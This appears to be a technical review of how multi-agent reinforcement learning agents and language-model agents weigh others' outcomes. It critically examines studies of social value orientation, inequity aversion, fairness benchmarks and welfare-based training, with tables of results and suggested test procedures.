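The study's most striking result is in Cleanup, where the mixed population scored 1,938.5 and the uniform one scored 563.8. But the populations also differ in their average angle, which is 75° for the mixed one and 90° for the uniform one. Since nobody trained a uniform population at 75°, the advantage might come from the lower angle instead of the mixture. An agent with a target below 90° has more reason to eat some apples itself, which could prevent the split even if all agents were alike.

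Uniform and mixed populations shared only one average angle, 45°, and there the mixture made little difference. The HarvestPatch returns were 764.1 and 665.9, a gap much smaller than the standard deviation of the mixed populations, and both Cleanup returns were close to zero. The comparison of medians is also hard to interpret, because a third of the uniform populations were at 0° and none of the mixed ones had an average that low.

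Comparing widely mixed populations with narrowly mixed ones is a better test. In HarvestPatch, a wider spread of angles was linked to a slightly higher median return when the average angle was high. In Cleanup, the same effect wasn't statistically significant. Four runs per uniform angle are also very few, given how much results varied. In the mixed Cleanup populations averaging 60°, the standard deviation of the results was larger than their mean.

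In the penalty version, a target of 45° means equal outcomes in a group of any size, and a target of 75° means that the others average 3.7 times as much as the agent. The 76° that gives equal weight in a group of five applies only to the projection version, so it doesn't explain the success at 75°.

### Practising with partners of different angles

Mixed angles can also produce varied training partners for a different agent. In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023), Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues trained agents at −15°, 0°, 60° and 75° with the projection version. They used grid-world versions of the stag hunt, Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, in which agents gather cooperative or defecting tokens before they meet. The share of cooperative tokens rose with the angle in all three games, while four agents trained without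 an SVO behaved alike. The same method produced varied behaviour in a five-player mushroom-eating game. Low-angle agents ate the kind that benefits only the eater, and some ate a harmful kind, while high-angle agents preferred the kinds that reward others.

The researchers then trained a selfish agent against these partners and tested it with unfamiliar ones. A score of 1 would mean that it did best of all the agents in every test, and 0 that it always did worst:

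| Game | Trained with SVO partners | Trained with selfish partners |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | **0.876** | 0.856 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | **0.745** |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.738 | **0.777** |

In the stag hunt, the agent learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, while an agent trained with selfish partners learned always to defect. The gain in score was small, however. In Chicken, the first agent also learned to adapt, but most of the unfamiliar partners tended to defect, and the agent trained with selfish partners handled some of those better.

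In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent learned to defect against everyone. Its practice partners either always cooperated or always defected, as expected from fixed angles on either side of the thresholds calculated above, and the best reply to both is to defect. But some of the unfamiliar partners cooperated only with agents that cooperated with them. A team that wants an agent to learn reciprocity therefore needs to include practice partners that reciprocate, which varying the angle won't produce.

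### Letting agents learn the weights

Choosing angles by hand becomes harder as groups grow and roles differ. *Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lets each agent learn how much of its reward to give to each of the others. The shares an agent receives define its orientation. In an example with three agents, one receives 0.6 of its own reward and 0.2 of each of the others', which corresponds to an angle of about 34°. Training also encourages the agents to form a few distinct roles and makes each agent's behaviour depend on its role. The groups developed a stable division of labour in social dilemmas of varying difficulty.

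Li and colleagues describe earlier methods that evolve the weights over generations, or adjust them to narrow the gap between a group's worst equilibrium and its best possible outcome. With these methods, the designer doesn't have to choose an angle, but somebody still has to make an ethical choice when defining the best outcome. If it means the highest collective return, the agents will learn whatever weights raise the total, even if one agent ends up cleaning all day for no reward.

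*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) works backwards from behaviour, estimating each agent's altruism from recordings of a group. On its scale, 1 means valuing others' welfare as much as one's own, 0 means ignoring it, and −1 means valuing harm to others as much as one's own welfare. This could help an auditor who has no access to the training code. But the method assumes that an agent is equally altruistic towards everyone, so it would be a poor fit for an inequity-averse agent, which gives positive weight to the welfare of those worse off than itself and negative weight to the welfare of those better off.

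### Combining altruism with fairness

An angle sets how much others count in total, but not how the benefits or the work should be divided. Wei and colleagues add a second parameter for this, in a paper formatted for a 2022 conference and posted online in July 2026. For two agents, their utility is

u = (a × own^ρ + (1 − a) × other's^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The weight a measures selfishness, and ρ measures tolerance of inequality. When ρ = 1, the function is a weighted sum, equivalent to a projection with tan θ = (1 − a)/a. Lower values of ρ give more weight to whoever has less. The formula therefore ignores inequality at ρ = 1, not at ρ = 0 as the paper states. The full version treats gains and losses separately because raising a negative number to a fractional power may not give a real number.

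In their harder version of Cleanup, the researchers used a = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. For small changes, an agent expecting the same return as its partner has an angle of about 67°. The angle rises to 76° if the agent expects twice as much as its partner and falls to 53° if it expects half as much. Like inequity aversion, the objective makes an agent more generous when it is ahead, but the angle stays positive, so the agent never gains from levelling down.

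The division of work matters. Pairs trained on the average of both rewards spent almost as much time cleaning in total, but one agent did all of it in every run, and the pairs earned 42% less. In the ordinary version of Cleanup, where the beam always works, both agents cleaned regularly in six of ten runs with the combined objective, three with inequity aversion and none with the average reward.

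Wei and colleagues then varied the two parameters separately. Reducing selfishness from a = 0.9 to 0.1 made the agents clean more, but at the lowest values of a both rewards and work became very unequal, much as in the uniform populations at 90°. Reducing ρ from 1 to −0.2, which gives more weight to fairness, hardly changed the total amount of cleaning, but the agents split the work and the apples more evenly.

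The fairness parameter had much less effect in Harvest. In groups of five, changing ρ from 1 to −1 made no significant difference, and even at −10 the agents still overused the apples somewhat. As with inequity aversion, there is little inequality to correct when every agent takes too many apples, so only greater concern for the others' future returns gives them a reason to stop. The researchers also note that their agents tend not to punish free riders, which could let selfish agents in their group exploit them.

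## Language-model agents: the weighting they show and how to change it

The agents in Cleanup and Harvest weigh others' outcomes according to a formula written into their reward. Developers of language models don't usually write such a formula, but a model that divides work or money among several people still favours some divisions over others, so it has a weighting in effect even if nobody chose one. Researchers can estimate this weighting by giving the model something to divide. But an unequal division may reflect either a weighting that puts something else ahead of equality or just a lack of skill at dividing things.

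### Dividing work among twelve recipients

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, had 20 language models each play the mayor of a town. The town's twelve members were smaller language models of varying ability. The mayor assigned each task, a factual question or a maths problem, to one member. That member earned a commission whether or not its answer was right, and the others earned nothing. After a wrong answer, the mayor could give the task to another member.

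There were 63 cases of 50 tasks each. Within each case, the researchers grouped tasks that the same members tended to do well on, so giving work to the strongest members always conflicted with spreading it around. They measured equality as 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks each member received, and efficiency as the number of right answers divided by the computing cost. The score multiplies the two. Shi and colleagues also scored four simple rules:

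| Who assigned the tasks | Equality | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (best score of the 20 models) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Kimi-K2 (most equal model) | 0.637 | 47.61 | 28.48 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS (most efficient model) | 0.446 | 69.46 | 28.06 |
| Grok 4 (least efficient model) | 0.619 | 34.93 | 22.20 |
| GPT-5 (worst score of the 20 models) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | **0.959** | 38.90 | **36.46** |
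| Rule: the members with the best returns so far | 0.250 | **122.19** | 31.24 |
| Rule: one of the six members with the best returns | 0.534 | 34.25 | 17.01 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |

(The scores differ slightly from the product of the two columns, probably because the researchers averaged over cases.) Random choice scored higher than 15 of the 20 models, and the fairness and efficiency rules scored higher than all 20.

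### Unequal but not efficient

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models have a strong utilitarian orientation, meaning that they prioritize the group's productivity even when this produces severe inequality. Every model did spread the work less evenly than random choice did, but it is much less clear that prioritizing productivity was the reason.

A model that sacrifices equality for efficiency should become more efficient. Compared with random choice, the efficiency rule lowered equality by 0.567 and raised efficiency by 88 points. GPT-5 lowered equality by 71% as much as the rule did but raised efficiency by only 12% as much. Even Hunyuan-TurboS, the most efficient model, lowered equality by 65% as much and raised efficiency by 40% as much. Grok 4 did worse than the fairness rule on both measures, so no weighting of equality and efficiency could justify its choices. Poor allocation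 therefore explains at least part of the result.

The study's data suggest one cause. Each mayor started with a table of the members' scores on standard tests, then saw a running record of what each member had achieved. Grok 4's assignments had a correlation of 0.88 with the initial test scores but only 0.26 with actual returns. For DeepSeek-V3, the figures were 0.56 and 0.76. A mayor who trusts high test scores over results will create inequality without gaining much from it. The table also listed accuracy, while the efficiency measure divides correct answers by computing cost, so a mayor who looked for the most accurate members could appear inefficient.

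"Utilitarian" is also a misleading name for what the benchmark measures. Each assignment pays one commission, so the members' total income is the same whoever gets the task. It even rises when a member fails, because the mayor then pays a second commission. Someone who wanted to maximize that total would have no reason to favour the strong members. Productivity matters only if somebody else, such as the rest of the town, benefits from the answers.

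Shi and colleagues also report that models become more utilitarian when they have to keep their reasoning short, but their detailed figures support only half of this claim. When nine models had to explain each choice in a single sentence, inequality rose in eight, but efficiency rose in only five.

Multiplying equality by efficiency to get the score is a value choice, because it makes a 1% gain in either worth the same. Kimi-K2 would rank first on equality alone, and Hunyuan-TurboS on efficiency alone. The researchers chose the product to reward balance, yet the efficiency rule scored higher than every model despite being very unequal. The instructions also told the mayors to assign work "fairly and efficiently", so the results show how the models interpreted that request, not what they would do without it.

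All 20 models date from 2025, and later ones may allocate better. Guo, Fang and colleagues tested newer models in Cleanup and Harvest, but each model controlled only its own agent rather than dividing something among other people.

### How models' fairness judgments differ from people's

*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) compares models with people on ten problems that Herreiner and Puppe gave to human participants in 2007. The task in each problem is to find the fairest way to divide a few goods, sometimes along with money, among people who value them differently. Hosseini and Khanna asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro to solve each problem 100 times.

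Their introductory example shows how fairness principles can conflict. One person values three goods at 45, 20 and 35, and the other values them at 35, 40 and 25:

| First person gets | Second person gets | Values | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third good | First good | 35, 35 | Equality |
| First good | Second and third goods | 45, 65 | Maximin |
| First and third goods | Second good | 80, 40 | The sum and the Nash product |

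The equal division is a small case of levelling down, because it leaves the second good unused and both people would do better under either of the other two divisions.

In Herreiner and Puppe's problems, people often chose the division that made outcomes most equal. The models rarely did unless that division also had some other attraction. They more often chose envy-free divisions, in which nobody would prefer another person's share to their own. Envy-freeness is also a fairness principle, with the advantage that it doesn't require interpersonal comparability, because each person judges all the shares by their own values. So models that choose unequal outcomes aren't necessarily ignoring fairness.

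The models' answers also depended on the form of the task. When Hosseini and Khanna gave them a menu of divisions and asked for the fairest, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently chose the equal one. The models may have failed to produce an equal division from scratch partly because that requires searching through many combinations. An auditor who used only one form of the task would reach the wrong conclusion about what these models favour.

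Two further results matter for agents that act on someone's behalf. The models mostly maximized total value unless the prompt explicitly asked for fairness. All four also changed their answers when the prompt made them one of the recipients, while people's answers did not change significantly when they were recipients. These models date from 2024, so the size of the gap may have changed, but any model is worth testing for a difference between creating a division and choosing one.

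### When the functions agree anyway

In many situations, a designer can put off choosing between social welfare functions because they all rank the same outcome first. *GT-HarmBench* contains 1,535 scenarios, such as an arms race in autonomous weapons, built on six simple two-player games. The sum, maximin and the Nash product agree on the best outcome in 90% of the scenarios, and the exceptions are all based on the game of Chicken.

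The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 shows why. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, for a total of 6, a lowest payoff of 3 and a product of 9. If one player defects, the total is 5 and the lowest payoff and product are both 0. If both defect, the total is 2 and the lowest payoff and product are both 1. The outcome with the highest total is also equal, so it is best under all three functions. This is common in symmetric games like these but much less common when a mayor hands out jobs, where one person's gain is another's loss.

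Even when the functions favour the same outcome, models often don't choose it. Fifteen models reached the outcome with the highest total in 61% of cases. In the prisoner's dilemma scenarios, Claude Opus 4.5 did so 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2% of the time. In scenarios like these, whether a model gives any weight to the other side matters much more than which function it uses.

The weight depended on how the researchers described the situation. In the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, adding numerical payoffs to the stories made models reach the best total less often, by an average of 10.6 percentage points. Given only the numbers, without a story, models defected in the prisoner's dilemma about 91% of the time. A test that uses bare payoff tables could therefore make a model look much more selfish than it would be in a realistic setting.

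Changing the situation can also help. In a test of six models, telling both players that a trusted mediator had privately recommended an action raised the share of best outcomes from 62% to about 93%. But in the game of Chicken, crashes rose from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with messages. Models often did not yield once they were told that the other player would.

### Setting the weighting with a prompt

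The simplest way to change a model's weighting is through its instructions. Shi and colleagues added four kinds of appeal to the mayor's instructions for ten of their models. Promising rewards for equal distributions or threatening penalties for unequal ones raised equality by 0.08 on average and lowered efficiency by 6 to 7 points. Arguing that fairness was a social norm or a value in itself raised equality by only 0.02 to 0.03. No appeal made any model's distributions as equal as those produced by random choice.

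These instructions say which way to move but not how far. A social value orientation (SVO) profile is more specific. Saponara and colleagues, whose comparison with human players came up earlier, gave each model a person's six answers to the slider measure, the resulting angle and its category, and told the model to act accordingly. In their centipede game, a player either takes 75% of the growing sum, which ends the game, or passes:

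| Turn | Player deciding | If they take: self, other | If they pass and the other then takes: self, other | Weight on the other needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 30, 10 | 20, 60 | 0.20 |
| 2 | B | 60, 20 | 30, 90 | 0.43 |
| 3 | A | 90, 30 | 40, 120 | 0.56 |
| 4 | B | 120, 40 | 50, 150 | 0.64 |
| 5 | A | 150, 50 | 60, 180 | 0.69 |

The last column gives the smallest weight at which passing is worthwhile, assuming that the other player takes at the next opportunity. For example, A should pass on turn 1 if 20 + 60w is more than 30 + 10w. If B passes on turn 6, both players get nothing in one version of the game and equal shares in the other.

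As expected, models with higher-angle profiles took less often. Models also generally took more often as the game went on, as the rising thresholds would suggest. The exception was the last turn of the version that can end with nothing, where higher angles made taking slightly more likely. This makes sense because passing would hurt both players.

On average, the profiles reduced the distance between the models' choices and human participants' choices by 25% in the version that can end with nothing and by 36% in the other. But the starting distance was large. In the first version, a player who tossed a coin at every turn was still closer to the human pattern than six of the eight models. GPT-5.4 Mini matched humans most closely in the second version even though it mostly failed the comprehension test for the game, so a close match doesn't show that a model understood the situation.

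A slider score also doesn't specify exactly where a model should stop. As calculated earlier, anyone with a weight between 0.43 and 1 scores about 37°. In this table, a person at the bottom of that range would take at turn 3, while someone near the top would pass on all five turns. A designer who wants a particular weight should therefore put that weight in the prompt and test whether the model follows it.

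### Asking a model for its angle

Saponara and colleagues also gave the models the slider measure without any profile. The angles changed with details that shouldn't matter. Reversing the order of the options lowered the angle on average, although it raised GPT-5.4's. Angles also tended to be higher when the models had to predict a participant's choice than when they had to choose as a participant. With the options in their usual order, switching from choosing to predicting moved GPT-5.4 from self-interested to prosocial.

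The researchers found no relation between these angles and how the models played the centipede game by default. GPT-5.1 always passed in the version with equal shares at the end, while GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, always took from the third turn on. An auditor therefore shouldn't treat a model's slider score as a measurement of its weighting, or assume that a new version behaves like the old one. The study tested the models with their reasoning turned off, so the results might differ for models that reason before choosing.

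### Giving a leader the persona

A designer may want to influence a group by setting the weighting of only one member. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, tested this in a simulation where agents harvest a shared resource that regrows after each of up to six rounds. Leaders, prompted with SVO personas ranging from competitive to altruistic, proposed a policy for each round. Some groups kept the same leader throughout, while in others four candidates with different personas competed for the votes of agents that had no persona.

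For groups of eight GPT-4o agents told to be truthful, the average results were:

| Leadership | Total harvest | Equality |
|---|---|---|
| Always a prosocial leader | **220.6** | **0.97** |
| Always an altruistic leader | 181.9 | 0.90 |
| Elected leaders | 178.6 | 0.79 |
| Always an individualistic leader | 165.1 | 0.76 |
| No leader | 118.1 | 0.76 |
| Always a competitive leader | 101.2 | 0.78 |

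Across all models and settings, groups with elected leaders harvested 55% more than groups without a leader, and 17% more than the average for groups with a fixed leader. However, the fixed-leader average includes competitive leaders, who usually exhausted the resource in the first round. In this table, a designer who can reliably make the leader prosocial does better without elections. Faulkner and colleagues see elections as useful for avoiding a bad leader when nobody knows the candidates' orientations. Voters mostly chose prosocial or altruistic candidates, and competitive ones often got no votes.

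The design partly explains the lower equality in groups with elections. All four candidates kept harvesting whether or not they won. In groups with one candidate of each type, the competitive candidate took about 11.5 units per round and the prosocial one took 4.7.

More concern for others didn't always raise the total. Groups of 20 GPT-4.1 agents with a fixed prosocial leader harvested about 29 units per round, although the resource could replace about 50 on average. Their total was 173, compared with 207 for groups that elected leaders from more self-interested candidates. The groups with elected leaders were less equal, scoring 0.80 on equality compared with 0.95.

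The problem with angles described earlier also affects the personas. Faulkner and colleagues took the category boundaries from the two-person slider measure but applied them to the average of everyone else's rewards. At 45° in a group of eight, each other agent would therefore count only a seventh as much as the leader. In practice, the angle doesn't fix the weight, because the model has to interpret the persona.

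### Training on user and model welfare

Prompts leave the model itself unchanged, and whoever writes the next prompt can override them. Training can build a social welfare function in more deeply. *GTAlign* trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on the score described earlier, the square root of the product of user welfare and model welfare. Before each reply, the model writes down estimated payoffs for itself and the user from answering directly, asking a clarifying question, or doing both, and then picks a strategy.

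The two welfare scores are weighted averages:

| Component | Weight in user welfare | Weight in model welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answer | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Suitable length | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Little delay from long reasoning | 0.3 | – |
| Correct reasoning format | – | 0.2 |
| Quality of the payoff table | – | 0.2 |

"Model welfare" here mostly measures whether the answer is good and whether the model follows the researchers' reasoning procedure, not whether the model has experiences or can be well off. Treating this measure as the welfare of a second party lets the model make up for a loss to the user by following the procedure more closely. If the user's welfare falls from 0.6 to 0.5 while the model's rises from 0.8 to 1, the product rises from 0.48 to 0.50, and training rewards the change.

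The researchers compared this reward with three others. These are the resulting levels of user welfare:

| Trained on | Maths | Writing | Ambiguous questions | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User welfare alone | 0.378 | **0.472** | **0.735** | **0.751** |
| Model welfare alone | 0.303 | 0.261 | 0.561 | 0.531 |
| Equal weights on both | 0.292 | 0.397 | 0.618 | 0.620 |
| Square root of the product | **0.417** | 0.465 | 0.656 | 0.622 |

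Training on user welfare alone was best for users on three of the four test sets. GTAlign's reward produced the highest combined welfare on all four, but it trained the model to increase that quantity. Of the two rewards that count both parties, the product was better for users than the sum on every test set, though only barely on the safety set. This is probably because user welfare was usually lower, and the product gives more weight to the party with less.

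Human raters were also more satisfied with GTAlign's answers, scoring them 4.15 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.73 for a model trained only to imitate good answers. But the raters didn't score the model trained on user welfare alone, so this study can't show that users benefit from counting the model's welfare too. Park and colleagues, who also study when a model should ask and when it should answer, count only users in their welfare function.

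GTAlign's training prompt tells the model to choose the strategy with the highest sum of payoffs, but the reward is based on their product. Suppose one strategy is worth 4 to the model and 1 to the user, and another is worth 2 to the model and 2.5 to the user. The first has the higher sum (5 against 4.5), but the second has the higher product (5 against 4). An auditor who reads only the prompt would therefore misidentify the function used in the reward.

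The payoff table also lets a company change the weighting after training. The researchers stopped the model once it had written the table, edited the numbers and let it continue. When they subtracted the cost of tokens from the user's payoffs, as a service that charges by length might do, the model answered directly instead of asking a question. They acknowledge that a company could use the same method to favour itself at users' expense. They argue that an explicit table makes this easier to audit, but that helps only people who can see the table.

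### What preference comparisons leave out

Many developers train models on comparisons, in which a person sees two answers and picks the better one. This limits which social welfare functions the developer can use, even though it seems to avoid choosing one. Suppose answer X is worth 9 to half of the users and 1 to the other half, while answer Y is worth 5 to everyone. Half of the users will tend to pick X and half Y. The choices would also split evenly if both answers were worth 5 to everyone. The sum ties in both cases, but Nash welfare and maximin rank Y higher in the first case and tie in the second, so the developer can't apply them using these choices alone.

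*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes results showing that one comparison per person can't distinguish cases like these. Under a standard model of how people make comparisons, such data are enough to approximate the utilitarian sum. A developer needs somewhat richer data, including how strongly people prefer one answer to another, to train a model on a function that gives priority to the worse-off.

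## Testing candidate functions side by side

Once designers have narrowed the choice to a few functions, they can train a group of agents on each and compare the results. Which function does best depends on the metric, how well the designers tuned each group, and conditions such as the number of agents and how much they can see.

### Choosing the metrics first

Besides the groups of five agents in Cleanup described earlier, Mohamed and colleagues trained groups of seven. The table compares three of these larger groups, with results averaged over eight runs. Benevolent agents gain whenever the others' average outcome rises. Some agents could see the others' true rewards, while the rest had to estimate them.

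| Metric | Benevolent, true rewards | Benevolent, estimated rewards | Inequity-averse, estimated rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | **2,609** | 1,953 | 1,069 |
| Median return | **541** | 352 | 155 |
| Nash welfare | 80 | **199** | 151 |
| Lowest return | 0 | 34 | **116** |
| Gini coefficient | 0.32 | 0.29 | **0.07** |
| Cleaning done by the two poorest | not reported | 86% | **34%** |

(The medians and Gini coefficients come from the average return at each rank, from richest to poorest.)

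The first group scores best on the total and the median, though two of its agents get nothing. The second scores best on Nash welfare, though its two poorest agents do most of the cleaning and eat 5% of the apples. The third scores best on the other metrics, though it produces 59% less than the first. A team that waits for the results before choosing a metric can therefore justify almost any function it already prefers.

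The team should write down the formulas too, because papers calculate the same metric differently. If one of two agents takes everything, the Gini coefficient is 0.5 under Hughes and colleagues' formula and 1 under Wei and colleagues' formula. With negative returns, the coefficient can fall outside its usual range. If one agent has 30 and the other −20, the first formula gives 2.5.

Nash welfare needs similar care. Mohamed and colleagues add 1 to each return before multiplying, so one agent with a return of zero doesn't reduce the whole score to zero. In Cleanup and Harvest they also count negative returns as zero, so a group that loses thousands to fines scores the same as one in which nobody eats.

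The reward metrics don't measure who does the work. Wei and colleagues applied their equality formula to both rewards and cleaning. On a scale where 1 means complete equality, their inequity-averse pairs scored 0.60 for rewards but only 0.22 for cleaning.

### A test procedure

With the metrics fixed, a designer can run the comparison in six steps:

1. Say in advance which metric will decide between candidates, and what minimum the others must meet.
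2. Add two comparison groups: selfish agents, and agents with a similar objective but no information about others.
3. Tune every candidate with the same effort, using a few runs.
4. Freeze the settings, train again with new random seeds, and keep the result of every run.
5. Repeat the test with different group sizes, views, starting positions, partners and values.
6. Record what the agents do as well as what they earn.

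The comparison group without information about others helps avoid crediting social preferences for results that agents can reach without them. In Mohamed and colleagues' version of Harvest, agents that only had their own reward rescaled reached a Nash welfare of 42 and a lowest return of 31. No group with a social preference matched either figure. High Nash welfare in that game therefore isn't evidence that agents care about each other.

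Separate runs matter because a search over many settings will find some that did well by luck. For Cleanup with five agents, Mohamed and colleagues tried 108 settings on three runs each. They scored each setting by its average minus its standard deviation, to avoid erratic ones, and then trained the winners from scratch in eight new runs. Luck still affected which settings won. For agents with a social value orientation (SVO), the setting that won on total return produced 1,405 apples in the new runs, fewer than the 1,710 from the setting that won on Nash welfare.

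Starting positions can determine which agents do the work that earns no reward. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (Kim and Sycara, 2025) modifies Cleanup so that two of the four agents start near the waste, and Harvest so that two start near the apples.

Tests need to vary the agents' partners, because testing only identical agents together doesn't show how easily a selfish newcomer could exploit them. Agents that dislike being ahead are known to be vulnerable to this.

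Agents' behaviour can also reveal what a score doesn't show. In *Fairness over Equality*, low and high earners fired equally often, but the time each type spent out of the game revealed the low earners' attacks on high earners.

### Learning without seeing others' rewards

Mohamed and colleagues compared benevolence, SVO and inequity aversion in three games. They also asked whether agents need to know each other's rewards, because agents outside a simulation usually can't access them. Cars from different manufacturers, for example, have no reason to report their objectives to one another.

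In this method, each agent learns to predict its own reward from its observations and actions, then applies the same model to another agent's. Once an agent has learned that eating an apple gives a reward of 1, it predicts that others also get a reward of 1 when they eat one. The agents still need each other's observations and actions during training, so the method removes only one of the unrealistic assumptions.

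The estimates can enter training in two places. They can change the agent's reward, as in earlier methods. Or they can leave the reward alone and change the policy update, so that training reinforces an action more strongly when things then go better than expected for others. The results for five agents in Cleanup were:

| Agents | Information about others' rewards | Total | Lowest return | Nash welfare |
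|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | none | 248 | 5 | 37 |
| Benevolent | true | **1,530** | 0 | 70 |
| Benevolent | estimated, in the update | 1,286 | 83 | 214 |
| SVO | true | 1,405 | 5 | 65 |
| SVO | estimated, in the update | 1,205 | 84 | 210 |
| Inequity-averse | true | 964 | 96 | 178 |
| Inequity-averse | estimated, in the reward, with look-ahead | 1,353 | **252** | **270** |

The last group's total was about 12% below the highest, but its agents shared the apples and the work. Its two poorest agents did 51% of the cleaning, compared with 96% in the most productive group. An equal share would be 40%.

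The loss in apples looks even smaller if we compare the groups that the researchers selected in tuning. They picked SVO agents with true rewards when choosing by total return, and the inequity-averse agents in the last row when choosing by Nash welfare. In the new runs, the inequity-averse agents gathered only 4% fewer apples than the SVO agents and had four times their Nash welfare.

Estimating rewards doesn't by itself make a group fairer. When benevolent agents used their estimates in the reward instead of the update, they gathered 1,512 apples and again left the poorest agent with nothing. Each row of the table has its own tuned settings, so the comparison is between complete training methods and doesn't isolate the effect of the social preference.

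### A look-ahead that helped and then hurt

Inequity-averse agents compare running totals of past rewards, in which older rewards count less. An agent that is cleaning therefore looks far behind one that has just eaten, even though apples will soon grow for the cleaner too. This probably explains why agents with true rewards stopped eating when the penalty for being ahead was strong. Because they stopped eating, a weak penalty was chosen during tuning.

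The look-ahead corrects this by adding an estimate of future rewards, which each agent makes by predicting what it would earn in the other agent's position. A cleaner beside a recovering field then looks less badly off. In Cleanup, this roughly doubled the total for inequity-averse agents that estimated rewards, so it probably explains much of the last row's success.

Those agents could see the whole map. The researchers then limited each agent's view to a 15 × 15 window, retuned every method and trained for longer. Without memory, the inequity-averse agents with the look-ahead now gathered no apples.

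The agents' estimates of others' rewards were still accurate, correlating at 0.98 or higher with the true rewards. Removing the look-ahead raised the total to 111. Agents with true rewards gathered 573 apples without the look-ahead and none with it, which suggests that the look-ahead caused the low totals. Each agent had to judge another's prospects from a view of a different part of the map, and it reacted to gaps that didn't exist.

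Benevolent agents that used estimates in the policy update still gathered about 1,280 apples, almost the same as before, and 1,725 with memory. A designer who tested only with a full view would have chosen the method that later failed completely.

### When the same agents always pay

The third game, Escape Room, shows why it matters whether a metric covers one episode or many. With five agents, at least three must pull a lever at the same time to open the door. Each agent that pulls loses 1 and each agent standing at the door when it opens gets 10, so the highest possible total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17.

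Several groups reached that total, but the same three agents paid in every episode. The total would have been the same if the agents had taken turns. Mohamed and colleagues therefore averaged each agent's return over many episodes before finding the lowest, which was −1 in these groups.

They then gave each agent a ledger of how everyone had done in past episodes, and reduced the reward an agent got from its gains if it had been ahead. For one inequity-averse group, this raised the lowest average return from −1 to 1.27 but cut the total from 17 to about 13. The agents had learned to share the lever-pulling but not to coordinate whose turn it was. Each pulled the lever at the first step about 35% of the time, so exactly three did so in only 18% of episodes.

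### Two opposite results in Harvest

Hughes and colleagues found that aversion to being behind helped a lot in Harvest. But in Mohamed and colleagues' version of the game, inequity-averse agents with true rewards had an average total of −1,935, while selfish agents earned 211.

The average doesn't describe a typical run. Its 95% interval is plus or minus 4,576. The average and interval fit one run at about −15,500 and seven near zero. At a loss of 51 per hit, the bad run would involve about 300 hits in a 1,000-step episode. Mohamed and colleagues report that these agents either almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another.

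In both studies, aversion to being behind gives agents a reason to fine whoever is ahead. But a fine also puts its target 50 further behind, so a target with the same aversion gains a reason to retaliate. In the 2018 study, the one agent that policed a group faced four selfish agents without this motive. In the 2026 study, all seven agents had it.

Retaliation probably isn't the whole explanation, since the benefit Hughes and colleagues found in 2018 wasn't limited to groups with only one such agent. The studies also differ in their maps, learning algorithms and group sizes, and the 2018 agents saw only the area around them. Nobody has changed these factors one at a time.

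Heavy fining also has causes other than inequity aversion. When Mohamed and colleagues increased the group to nine, even benevolent agents with true rewards had an average total of −2,268. In contrast, seven inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards, a look-ahead and a weaker penalty for being behind kept harvesting and earned 271.

The name "Harvest" also covers several different games. Guo and colleagues include an open field, a version with two rooms that each have a single entrance, and one in which particular players must defend a room. Across the studies, groups range from two agents to ten, and a hit may fine an agent or remove it for a while. A designer considering inequity aversion should test it with the sanctions the real agents will have.

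High totals in Harvest can also be misleading. Mohamed and colleagues' benevolent agents with true rewards earned a total of 657, three times as much as selfish agents, but one agent received about 560 of it.

### Agents that value apples differently

Estimating another agent's reward from one's own experience works best when both agents value things the same way. To test what happens when they don't, Mohamed and colleagues gave two of the five agents in Cleanup a reward of 2 per apple and the other three a reward of 1. An agent that relied on estimates then assumed that every other agent got the same reward per apple as it did.

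These agents still shared more evenly than agents with true rewards. The poorest earned 101 instead of 1 in the benevolent groups, 121 instead of 16 in the SVO groups, and 224 instead of 117 in the inequity-averse groups. But no group took into account that two of the agents valued apples more. Those two ate about as many apples as the others, so they earned about twice as much.

Whether that is fair depends on the scale the designer chose earlier. If all five eat the same number of apples, the Gini coefficient is 0 for apples and 0.17 for rewards. Someone maximizing the sum of rewards would want the two to eat more and the other three to clean. The researchers reused settings from the original game, so a stronger penalty might still make agents with true rewards respond to the difference.

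### Training for both total and equality

Some methods directly optimize for both a high total and an even distribution. In *Beyond Mandatory Federations*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) let agents join a "federation" that maintains two shared policies, one that maximizes the average reward and one that keeps rewards equal. Training pulls each participating agent's policy towards both. In a second method, agents exchange information about their policies in small groups, with no central federation.

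In Cleanup and Harvest with three and five agents, both methods produced higher total rewards than training on the average reward, on the lowest reward or on inequity aversion. They distributed rewards about as equally as an earlier method that required everyone to join. In three resource-sharing games, agents outside the federation earned less than participants, so joining seems to be in an agent's own interest. However, the researchers fixed who took part, and they left it to future work to let agents join and leave freely and to measure how easily others could exploit participants.

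The methods did less well on equality in a scheduling game with a single resource, where agents trained on the average reward shared more evenly. The federation's equality objective also compares rewards at each step, so it counts taking turns as inequality.

Kim and Sycara modify the training update instead. Each agent calculates which change to its policy would raise its own return and which would raise the group's average. If the two changes conflict, the agent follows the one that raises the lower return, after removing the part that would reduce the other. Kim and Sycara prove that the two returns converge if such conflicts keep occurring and certain other assumptions hold. They count only rewards earned in the game, not gifts, because a cleaner who receives gifts during training may still never eat an apple.

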